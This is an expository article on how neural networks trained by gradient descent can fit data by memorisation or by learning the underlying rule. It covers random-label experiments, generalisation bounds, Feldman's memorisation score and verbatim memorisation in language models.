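# Memorisation versus concept learning in networks trained by gradient descent

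## Training, testing and the two ways to fit the data

A neural network can reach the right answers on its training examples by memorisation or by concept learning. A network that memorises stores information particular to each example. A network that learns the concept finds the rule behind the labels, so it can also label inputs that never appeared in training. Either kind can get every training example right, so the score on those examples can't be used to distinguish them. People who build networks mostly want one that learns the concept, because they need answers for cases that nobody has labelled yet. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the examples of tomorrow's stock prices and a patient without a diagnosis.

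### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. In the tasks discussed here, the input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the output is a probability for each possible label. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and repeats this over several layers. The last layer produces a score for each label. The network converts these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, the scores for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, which become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's answer is the label with the highest probability, here chicken.

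Before training, the weights are usually random and the answers are worthless. To improve them, one needs a number for how bad they are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $w$ the whole list of weights. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs 0.152 bits. A probability of 0.5 costs exactly 1 bit, and a probability of 0.01 costs 6.64 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. (Many texts use the natural logarithm, which gives the same quantity in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits are also the natural unit for how much a network has stored about its training set.)

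The gradient of this loss is a list with one entry per weight, saying how fast the loss rises if that weight goes up slightly while the others stay put. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, write one step as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this until the weights barely change.

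For the photo of the chicken, the gradient of the loss with respect to the three scores, using natural logarithms, is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, or (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). If the scores were themselves the adjustable weights and the step size were 1, one step would move them to 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20. The probability of "chicken" would rise from 0.69 to 0.78, and the loss on this photo would fall from 0.54 to 0.35 bits. In a real network, the chain rule carries the same correction back through the layers to each weight. Most training also uses a small random batch of examples at each step instead of the full set, which is called stochastic gradient descent.

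Gradient descent updates the weights using their current values, the training examples and the slope of the loss. It does not require the network to learn a rule, so any change to the weights that lowers the loss on those examples is sufficient.

Training minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of wrong answers because a tiny change in a weight almost never flips an answer, so the count of mistakes is flat nearly everywhere and its gradient there is zero. Cross-entropy still has a slope in those flat regions. It can keep falling even after the network gets every training example right, since raising the probability of a correct label from 0.6 to 0.99 still lowers it. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the weights after that point.

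### Training error and test error

The training error is the share of training examples that the network labels wrongly. The test error is the share of fresh examples that it labels wrongly. Fresh examples come from the same source as the training examples but were not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network with a training error of 2% and a test error of 10% has a gap of 8 percentage points. If the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

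A test error should be compared with the chance level, which is the error rate of guessing without regard to the input. With $k$ equally common labels, the chance level is $1 - 1/k$, or 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. The test set must also be large enough to give a precise estimate. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* gives the standard calculation, in which the standard deviation of a test error measured on $n$ examples is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Reducing this bound to one percentage point takes 2,500 examples, and fitting two standard deviations within one point takes 10,000. The calculation assumes that nobody chose the network by its score on the same test set, so the bound is not guaranteed when researchers try many networks and keep the one with the best test score.

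Models are ranked on the test set, while "anything goes on the training set", in the words of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Memorising the training examples is therefore allowed, and modern networks have ample capacity for it. Most are overparametrised, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit every training example exactly. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a model with more free parameters than distinct examples could in theory give each example a degree of freedom of its own.

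Hardt and Recht use a linear model to show that zero training error is compatible with a test error at chance level, even when weights with a low test error exist too. The model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and there are $n$ training examples with correct labels and $m$ test examples with random labels. Requiring the model to produce all of these labels gives $n + m$ linear equations, one per example, with one unknown per weight. If there are more than $n + m$ weights, the equations have a solution (barring inputs that are linearly dependent). That solution gets every training label right and does no better than guessing on the test set. Hardt and Recht fairly call the example pathological, since nobody would have a reason to fit random labels to a test set.

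Many large networks do well on fresh examples, although the same networks can also fit labels drawn at random. So one can't infer the test error from the training error.

### The rule and the answer sheet

The rule of a task is the function that assigns the correct label to every possible input, seen or unseen. Learning theory calls this function a concept. The usage goes back at least to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), one of the founding papers of computational learning theory. The paper represents concepts as Boolean functions, which map a list of yes-or-no facts to a yes or a no. For Valiant, a learner has learned a concept once it has worked out a program for recognising it without being given the program explicitly.

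In the basic version of Valiant's criterion, the learner draws examples at random and must, with probability at least $1 - 1/h$, produce a program that gives no false positives and misses at most a fraction $1/h$ of the true cases, weighted by how often they occur. At $h = 100$, for example, the learner must succeed at least 99% of the time, and success means missing at most 1% of the true cases. The learner may use more computing time as $h$ grows, but only polynomially more. The criterion applies only to the program's answers, not to how it computes them.

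Dive into Deep Learning contrasts memorising with learning patterns through two students preparing for an exam. Ellie learns the answers to past papers by heart, while Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns and gets about 90% of questions right. If the exam reuses old questions, Ellie scores 100% and beats Irene. If the questions are new, Ellie's memorised answers won't help, while Irene may still get 90%. The past papers correspond to the training set, and Ellie's perfect score on them is no evidence that she can do the subject.

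The purest form of what Ellie does is a computer program that stores each training input with its label, looks up any input it has stored, and guesses the label of any other. If identical inputs always have the same label, the program has zero training error after one pass through the data. Its error on new inputs is at chance level.

Real learners rarely rely only on memory or only on a rule. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the subject, points out that schoolchildren learn multiplication tables by heart although a method for multiplying exists. A network could likewise learn a rule and also memorise some of its training examples, so evidence that it has memorised something doesn't show that it hasn't learned the rule.

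### Two tasks with known rules

Nobody can write down the rule that separates photos of cats from photos of dogs, so it is hard to check whether a network has learned that rule. Checking is easier on tasks whose rule can be written in one line.

The first comes from Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. Each input is a picture of a 13 by 13 grid, 169 squares in all, and each square is black with probability 1/2. The label says whether the number of black squares is even or odd, a property known as parity. A picture with 84 black squares is even; paint one more square black and it is odd. More generally, a parity task can count only the squares in some chosen set $S$ and ignore the others. Writing $x_i = -1$ for a black square and $x_i = +1$ for a white one, the label is then the product

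$$p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

which is +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one. There are $2^{169}$ such rules, one for each choice of $S$, and the picture task is the one where every square counts.

Abbe and Sandon used 1,000 training images and a network with three hidden layers of 128 units. With one input per square, this network has about 55,000 weights, or 55 for every training image. A stored table for this task would have 1,000 rows, each with an arrangement of 169 squares and the word "even" or "odd". Since there are about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$ possible pictures, a fresh one will practically never match a row. Looking for the most similar row doesn't help either. The closest stored picture will typically differ from the fresh one in dozens of squares, and that number is as likely to be odd as even, so the stored label will be right only about half the time. The rule needs almost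 no memory, because it only involves going through the grid and switching between "even" and "odd" at each black square. Guessing gives an error of 50% on average, and on 1,000 test images any measured error between about 47% and 53% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The second task is addition modulo 113, as set up in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 112. The label is their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on all the others, so the test error is exact rather than an estimate from a sample. Guessing is wrong 112 times out of 113, so the chance level of error is about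 99.1%. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a cross-entropy of 6.82 bits.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied a range of such tasks in *Grokking*. They presented each number to the network as a separate symbol "with no internal structure" rather than as digits, and Nanda and colleagues did the same. Nothing in the input shows that 57 is next to 56. The network has to work out how the symbols relate from the training sums alone, which Power and colleagues compare to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

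A network can fit the training data for modular addition by storing the answers in a table or by learning the rule, which is to add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The complete table has 113 rows and 113 columns, and the training data fills about 3,830 of its 12,769 cells. Unlike the table for the parity task, it is small enough to store in full. A network that had stored every cell would answer every input correctly, so no test of its answers could distinguish it from a network that had learned the rule. The task can separate the two ways of fitting the data only because 70% of the cells are kept out of training.

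A network could also fall between the two, storing its 3,830 cells and learning only that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. For roughly 30% of the fresh sums, the same sum in the other order is in the training set, so the network would get those right and guess the rest. Its test error would be about 70%, far below the chance level, even though it had no method for adding.

Two networks can train on the same 3,830 sums and both reach zero training error, even though one has stored the answers in a table and the other has learned to add. The training loss can also be close to zero for both, so further evidence is needed to show which one has learned the rule.

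## Zero training error and why it is reached whatever the labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on random labels to find out whether a network can reach zero training error when there is no rule to learn. Researchers had asked since the 1990s why networks with so many weights do well on new examples (Nagarajan, 2021, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*), but the random-label experiment brought the question to wide attention.

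### Training on random labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, with 50,000 photos for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained each network once on the true labels and once on the same photos with every label replaced by one drawn at random from the ten classes. Each photo kept its random label throughout training, and the training settings were the same in both runs. The second run is a random-label control, in which the network can fit the labels only by memorising them.

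Their main network was a small version of Inception, an image classifier that applies the same small filters all over the picture. It had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training photo. It reached 100% training accuracy on both sets of labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on the random ones, where guessing gives 10%. The other networks behaved in much the same way:

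| Network | Weights | Training error, random labels | Test error, true labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0% | 14.25% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.18% | 23.93% | 90.14% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0% | 47.61% | 89.52% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.66% | 49.49% | 89.39% |

Random labels slowed training down, but only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, and then it fell quickly.

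Zhang and colleagues also destroyed the structure of the photos. In one version they rearranged the pixels of every photo in the same way, in another they rearranged each photo differently, and in a third they replaced the photos with random noise. The network still fitted the training set every time. It started to fit the noise sooner than random labels on real photos. They suggest this is because noise images differ more from each other than photos of the same class do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

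Zhang and colleagues also tested partly corrupted labels by replacing each true label, with probability $p$, by a class drawn at random. At $p = 0.5$ about 45% of the labels are wrong, because a random draw is sometimes correct. Training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as $p$ approached 1. At moderate levels the network fitted all the wrong labels and still did much better than chance on new photos.

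The result nearly holds on a much larger task, ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photos in 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network trained on random labels fitted 95.20% of them without being tuned to do so. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### What weight decay and dropout prevented

The usual defence against memorisation is regularisation, which changes training to favour simpler solutions. Weight decay does this by steadily shrinking the weights, and dropout by switching off a random selection of a layer's outputs at each step.

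With weight decay at its default strength, the small Inception and the network with three plain hidden layers still fitted every random label on CIFAR-10, and the one with a single hidden layer fitted 99.21% of them. AlexNet failed to converge, so weight decay prevented memorisation in that case. Strong enough weight decay would prevent it in any network by pushing all the weights towards zero, but Zhang and colleagues report only the default strengths. On ImageNet, weight decay and dropout together lowered the share of random labels fitted from 95.20% to 91.18%.

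Regularisation also mattered less than expected on the true labels. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, when all the regularisers were removed, but it was still hundreds of times better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small generalisation gap.

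### A network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can fit any labels whatsoever. For $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers, a network with two layers and $2n + d$ weights is enough. It computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\ 0)$$

The $d$ weights in $a$ turn each input into a single number, $a \cdot x$, called its projection. Each of the $n$ hidden units has a threshold $b_j$ and outputs the amount by which the projection exceeds it, or zero if the projection is below it. The $n$ output weights $w_j$ then combine the hidden units' outputs into one number.

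The first step of the proof is to choose $a$ so that no two training inputs have the same projection. If the inputs are all different, almost any random choice will do. The next step is to sort the examples by their projections and put one threshold just below each projection. The first projection then exceeds only the first threshold, the second exceeds the first two, and so on. This makes the output weights easy to find, because the equation for the first example contains only $w_1$, the equation for the second contains only $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each later equation adds one new unknown. Such a triangular system always has a solution if each new unknown has a nonzero coefficient.

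Suppose that three inputs have projections 1, 2 and 3, that the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and that the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

$$\begin{aligned} 0.5\,w_1 &= 1 \\ 1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= 0 \\ 2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

The first gives $w_1 = 2$, the second gives $w_2 = -6$, and the third gives $w_3 = 10$. The same steps would fit any other labels. If the third label were 0, for example, $w_3$ would be 8 and the other two weights would not change.

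The labels 1, 0, 1 happen to fit a simple rule, in which odd numbers get 1 and even numbers get 0. The rule gives 0 for an input with projection 4, but the network outputs $2 \times 3.5 - 6 \times 2.5 + 10 \times 1.5 = 7$, which isn't one of the labels. With thresholds of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9, the network would also fit the three examples exactly, but its output at 4 would be 911.

For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 2,352 (the networks received 28 by 28 pixels in three colours). A network of this kind therefore needs 102,352 weights to give every training photo any label from 0 to 9, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. For the parity task with 1,000 pictures of 169 squares, 2,169 weights would be enough.

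### Why gradient descent finds a fit

The proof shows that suitable weights exist by solving a triangular system, but gradient descent doesn't find weights that way and could in principle get stuck at a high loss. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that this is very unlikely in a two-layer network with enough hidden units. They used the squared difference between output and label as the loss, which is simpler to analyse than cross-entropy, and their main theorem covers the case where only the first layer is trained.

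Their approach is to follow the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. Let $u_i$ be the output on example $i$ and $y_i$ its label. If the steps are very small, the outputs change at the rate

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} H_{ij}\,(y_j - u_j)$$

Here $y_j - u_j$ is the remaining error on example $j$, and $H_{ij}$ measures how much correcting that error changes the output on example $i$. $H_{ij}$ is large if the two inputs are similar and activate many of the same hidden units. In a very wide network, each unit contributes only a small part of the change in the output, so its weights barely move during training. The matrix $H$ therefore stays close to its starting value, which depends on the inputs and the random initial weights but not on the labels.

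All the errors shrink to zero if the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above zero, because then no combination of errors produces corrections that cancel out completely. Du and colleagues show that this condition holds in a wide enough network as long as no input is a multiple of another. The labels only have to be bounded.

Their formula also gives the effect of the labels on training speed. Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, with both outputs starting at zero. In the limit of infinite width, $H$ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. If both labels are 1, correcting one output also helps correct the other, and the errors shrink at a rate of 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the labels are 1 and −1, the corrections partly cancel and the rate is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, so training takes twice as long, but the errors still shrink to zero. For inputs only 10 degrees apart, opposite labels take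 nearly 28 times as long as equal ones. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw, since random labels often give similar photos different classes, and noise images are less similar to each other than photos are.

However, the width the theorem requires grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, which for 50,000 photos means more than $10^{28}$ hidden units. Real networks fit random labels with far fewer, so the theorem explains how fitting can work regardless of the labels better than it explains how Inception fits them.

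### Cross-entropy after a perfect fit

With a squared loss, training is over once every output equals its label. Cross-entropy has no such end point, because the network turns its scores into probabilities that are all above 0. The correct label's probability therefore stays below 1, and the loss stays above 0.

With two labels, the loss on an example is $\log_2(1 + e^{-u})$ bits, where $u$ is the lead of the correct label's score over the other. The loss is 0.183 bits for a lead of 2, 0.026 bits for a lead of 4 and 0.0005 bits for a lead of 8. Once a network gets every training example right, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles all the leads (ignoring any constant terms), which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger.

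Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for a linear classifier that can fit all its training labels, the size of the weights after $t$ steps is roughly proportional to $\log t$ and the loss is roughly proportional to $1/t$. A single training example illustrates why. When the lead $u$ is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to $e^{-u}$, so $u$ grows at a rate of about $e^{-u}$. This gives $u \approx \log t$ and a loss of about $1/t$.

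The direction of the weights also converges, though very slowly, to the one that gives the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Because those examples have the smallest leads, they have the largest remaining losses and supply almost all of the gradient late in training.

Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the training error fell from 4% to 0% and the training loss from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the size of the last layer's weights doubled. The error on held-out photos fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the cross-entropy on those photos rose from 0.52 to 1.18. It rose because larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident, and confident mistakes add more to the cross-entropy.

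Gradient descent's tendency towards wide margins may help explain why training often ends with a low test error. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that, among weights that fit the training labels, standard bounds are better for those with a large margin. But gradient descent also tends towards wide margins on random labels, where no model does well on fresh examples. The size of the weights isn't a reliable guide to test error either. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model exactly to a set of handwritten digits, changing the image preprocessing halved the test error but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390.

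### The argument from a perfect fit

A network that labels all 50,000 training photos correctly has not necessarily found what the photos in each class have in common. To conclude that it has, we would have to rule out both luck and the possibility that it stored 50,000 separate answers.

Luck cannot explain zero training error, since the chance of guessing 50,000 labels correctly with ten classes is $10^{-50{,}000}$. Storage cannot be ruled out, because the same networks, trained with the same settings on random labels, stored all 50,000 separate answers, or very nearly all in the case of AlexNet and the network with a single hidden layer.

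The argument does work for models that are too small to store their training set. Suppose that a model has $k$ yes-or-no settings and can therefore compute at most $2^k$ functions. A standard result in learning theory is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, all of these functions satisfy

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 settings, 50,000 examples and zero training error, the test error is at most 8.4% with 99% probability. The small Inception, at 32 bits per weight, has about 53 million such settings, and the same formula gives a limit of about 1,900%. Since an error can't exceed 100%, this limit doesn't constrain the network's test error.

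The experiment shows that the network could have memorised the true labels too, but not that it did. A network may well memorise labels when there is no rule to find and learn a rule when there is one.

### Rademacher complexity and empty bounds

Counting settings is a crude way to measure how flexible a network is. A more refined measure is the Rademacher complexity, which is defined directly by the ability to fit random labels. For two labels, +1 and −1, it is

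$$\hat{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all functions the network can compute with any weights, and each label $\sigma_i$ is set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. A function's score is the sum divided by $n$, which is 1 if the function matches every label and 0 if it matches half of them. The complexity is the best score in $F$ for each series of tosses, averaged over all possible series.

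If $F$ contains only "always +1" and "always −1", the complexity is 0.5 for three examples and about 0.004 for 50,000. If $F$ contains a function for every possible labelling, the complexity is exactly 1 for any number of examples.

With high probability, the test error is at most the training error plus $\hat{R}$ plus a small term that shrinks as $n$ grows. For a network that can fit any labels, this bound is slightly above 100%, which is uninformative because no test error can exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues expect $\hat{R}$ to be close to 1 for many of the networks they tested. The VC dimension, another classical measure of complexity, has the same problem. It is the largest number of examples that a model can label in every possible way, and it usually grows with the number of weights.

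Zhang and colleagues raise a related objection to uniform stability, which measures the largest change in loss that replacing a single training example can cause. Its definition doesn't depend on how the labels relate to the inputs, so it can't explain why the same procedure leads to a test error of 14% on one set of labels and 90% on another. In a 2021 restatement, which Wilson (2025) quotes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, they argued more generally that a measure with the same value on natural and randomised data can't be a good measure of generalisation.

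An empty bound is no evidence that the test error is high, and other bounds need not be empty. According to Nagarajan, these bounds fail because they cover every function the network could compute, including ones that training would never produce from real data. A bound that covers only the functions that training tends to find could be much lower.

One way to get such a bound is to reuse the formula for $k$ settings, with $k$ now the number of bits needed to describe the trained network in a code fixed before seeing the data. A network that has zero training error on CIFAR-10 and can be described in 36,000 bits would have a test error of at most about 50%. If the labels are random, the description typically has to be much longer. Fifty thousand random choices among ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all typically needs at least that many, which pushes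 the bound above 100%.

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) applied a sharper version of this idea to networks trained to be compressible. On CIFAR-10 with the true labels, it guaranteed a test error of at most 58.2%, with 95% confidence. This is well below the chance level of 90%, though still far above the errors that good networks achieve. When the labels were shuffled, the bound was 100% at every level of compression. The bound therefore distinguishes true labels from shuffled ones, which Rademacher complexity does not.

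Lotfi and colleagues also obtained a much better bound of 16.6% by first training a network on part of the data and then bounding only what changed afterwards. They acknowledge that this explains little. Almost all the learning happens before the bound applies, so the result is close to an ordinary test on held-out examples.

Wilson thinks the success of compression bounds shows that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. He also points out that neural networks aren't the only models that can fit noise. A polynomial of degree 150 can too, and it will still fit a sensible curve to structured data if its training penalises the higher powers more heavily. Four years earlier, Hardt and Recht thought that the theory still lagged behind the experiments. Wilson seems right that the classical measures were a poor choice and that better ones existed. But a compression bound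 applies to a network that has already been trained, and he still calls it an open question why larger networks tend to end up more compressible than smaller ones.

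## Memorisation: what it is and how a memorising network behaves

Whether a network has memorised its training labels depends partly on the definition of memorising. Researchers use the word to mean fitting a label that follows no pattern, getting an example right only because it was in the training set, or reproducing a training text word for word. These usually occur together, but not always.

### Labels that follow no pattern

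The random-label experiments use the simplest meaning of memorisation, because a network can fit random labels only by memorising them. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) uses this as its working definition, treating memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise. The definition is easy to apply, but only to randomised data. With ordinary photos, nobody knows in advance which labels a network could have worked out from the others.

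### Feldman's score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition that applies to any labelled example. It compares networks trained on the full training set $S$ with networks trained on the same set minus example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure and $h$ is a network it produces. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights.

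Suppose 100 networks train on a set that includes an ordinary photo of a cat, and all of them label it correctly. If 95 out of 100 networks trained without the photo also label it correctly, the photo's score is 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. For a photo of a hairless cat in a jumper, the counts might be 98 and 13, which gives a score of 0.85. Feldman treats a label as memorised if the score is above a threshold such as 0.5. A random label from ten classes scores about 0.9, because networks that never saw it predict it a tenth of the time.

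Feldman shows that the average score equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over training sets. The first term averages to the training accuracy. The second averages to the accuracy on fresh data, because example $i$ is fresh to a network that trained without it. The small Inception network had a gap of about 14 percentage points on the true CIFAR-10 labels, so its average score should be about 0.14. Scores are rarely negative, so fewer than 29% of the photos can have scores above 0.5. The network could memorise all 50,000 labels, but by this definition it memorised only a minority of the true ones.

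According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), estimating the scores directly with standard deviation $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ training runs for every example. At $\sigma = 0.1$, that is about five million runs for CIFAR-10. Another method needs fewer runs because it uses the same networks to score every example. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data and, for each example, compares the networks trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had estimated scores of 0.3 or more.

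A low score doesn't show that the network has learned the rule for addition. For example, the network that stores 30% of the sums modulo 113 has learned only that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. If both 20 + 57 and 57 + 20 are in the training set, removing one of them changes nothing, so each has a score of zero even though the network has simply stored the answer.

### Reproducing a training text

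For language models, memorisation often means the ability to reproduce training text. A typical test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used tests of this kind in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of copies of the passage in the training data and the length of the prompt.

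However, a model can also print the right text without having seen it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model asked to add two numbers can give the correct answer even if that sum was never in its training data. They also give the example of a training text that states the value of $2^{100}$, a number with 31 digits. A model that can do the multiplication would print all of them, and the reproduction test would count this as memorisation. Its score under Feldman's definition would be close to zero, since the model would be right with or without the text. (Morris and colleagues prefer to measure memorisation in bits.)

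Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested how common such cases are. They trained language models, collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete from the first half, deleted every exact copy from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on a model with a billion weights and found a share above 60%.

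Most of this is weaker evidence of rule learning than it looks. Liu and colleagues searched for near-copies of some of the surviving passages and found them every time, so the model had in effect seen the text. After they deleted everything that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, only about 1% of the completions survived. A larger share of these followed a recognisable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals.

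Feldman's score and the reproduction test also give different results for text with many copies. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to documents by comparing the share of tokens that models predict correctly with and without the document in training. For each collection of text, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A news item written in capital letters scored 0.65, while a template notice about stock options, which appears many times with different company names, scored 0.04. The reproduction test tends to pick out this sort of repeated text. A model may well have stored the template, but the score is low because removing one copy has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

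To separate memorisation from ordinary predictability, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. A model with 32 billion weights correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, compared with 1.84% for articles written after that data ended. Nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability.

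A model can have memorised a passage that it will practically never print. Using 50-token continuations from books, Cooper and colleagues could attribute a passage to memorisation even when the model's probability of printing it was as low as about $10^{-27}$, because comparable unseen passages had even lower probabilities.

### Whether a memorising network is a lookup table

A network trained on random labels might be expected to work like a lookup table. A table stores each entry separately, so adding unrelated entries shouldn't make any entry easier to store. For an unseen input, it must either return an arbitrary label or use a nearest-neighbour rule, which returns the label of the most similar stored input.

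Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, note that the training data and a few settings completely determine a nearest-neighbour rule. They tested whether the same holds for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each class, they used an image generator to find pictures that one network responded to strongly, then showed these pictures to other networks. Networks trained on true labels responded in nearly the same way, even when their architectures differed, whereas those trained on the same random labels responded differently, even when only their starting weights differed.

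Attri and Guth followed this up with a larger experiment in *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026). They trained 20 convolutional networks, differing only in their starting weights, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photos with the same random labels. They trained another 20 on the true labels and 20 more on images of random pixels, which are also unrelated to their labels.

To measure disagreement, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_m$ is the list of probabilities that network $m$ gives to the ten classes, $\bar{p}$ the average of these lists over all $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy (the uncertainty of a list of probabilities), the divergence is

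$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If one network assigns probability 1 to a photo showing a cat and another assigns probability 1 to it showing a dog, their average prediction is fifty-fifty, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both networks assign cat and dog equal probability, the divergence is zero, because it measures disagreement between the networks and not uncertainty they share.

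With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test photos. With random labels, the networks disagreed more for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training photos. On the test photos, their confidence and disagreement both kept rising while their accuracy stayed near chance. The contrast between training and new images was even stronger with random pixels, where disagreement on new images was close to what it would be if each network picked a class independently at random. Disagreement on real photos was somewhat below that level, though Attri and Guth don't treat the comparison as a test of independence.

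This rules out a nearest-neighbour rule that all the networks share, because 20 networks with the same stored photos, labels and measure of similarity would give identical answers. Each network may still apply such a rule with its own measure of similarity, which depends on its starting weights.

### How many presentations an example needs

Attri and Guth also measured how often a network must see an example before memorising it. They trained on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the number of passes through the data, $t_{95}$, that the network needed to get 95% of them right. Each pass presents every example once. With a fixed batch size of 108, the results fitted the formula

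$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The value of $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions, while $a$ differed. Taking $b$ as 75,000, the formula gives these numbers of presentations:

| Training data | $a$ | 3,125 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

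The number of presentations each example needed fell as the training set grew, even when the labels were random. This is expected for true labels, because each photo helps with the others, but a random label carries no information about any other random label. Shared features of natural photos can't fully explain the drop, because it also occurred with random pixels. These results rule out fully independent storage, in which only an example's own presentations count.

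One pass takes $n/108$ updates of the weights, so the total number of updates is $an/108 + b/108$. The second term is about 700 updates, regardless of the number of examples or the kind of labels. This suggests that training needs a fixed number of updates to get started, then a constant number per example. In a larger training set, the other examples would supply more of the start-up updates, so each example would need fewer presentations. The interaction between examples would then be real but fairly simple.

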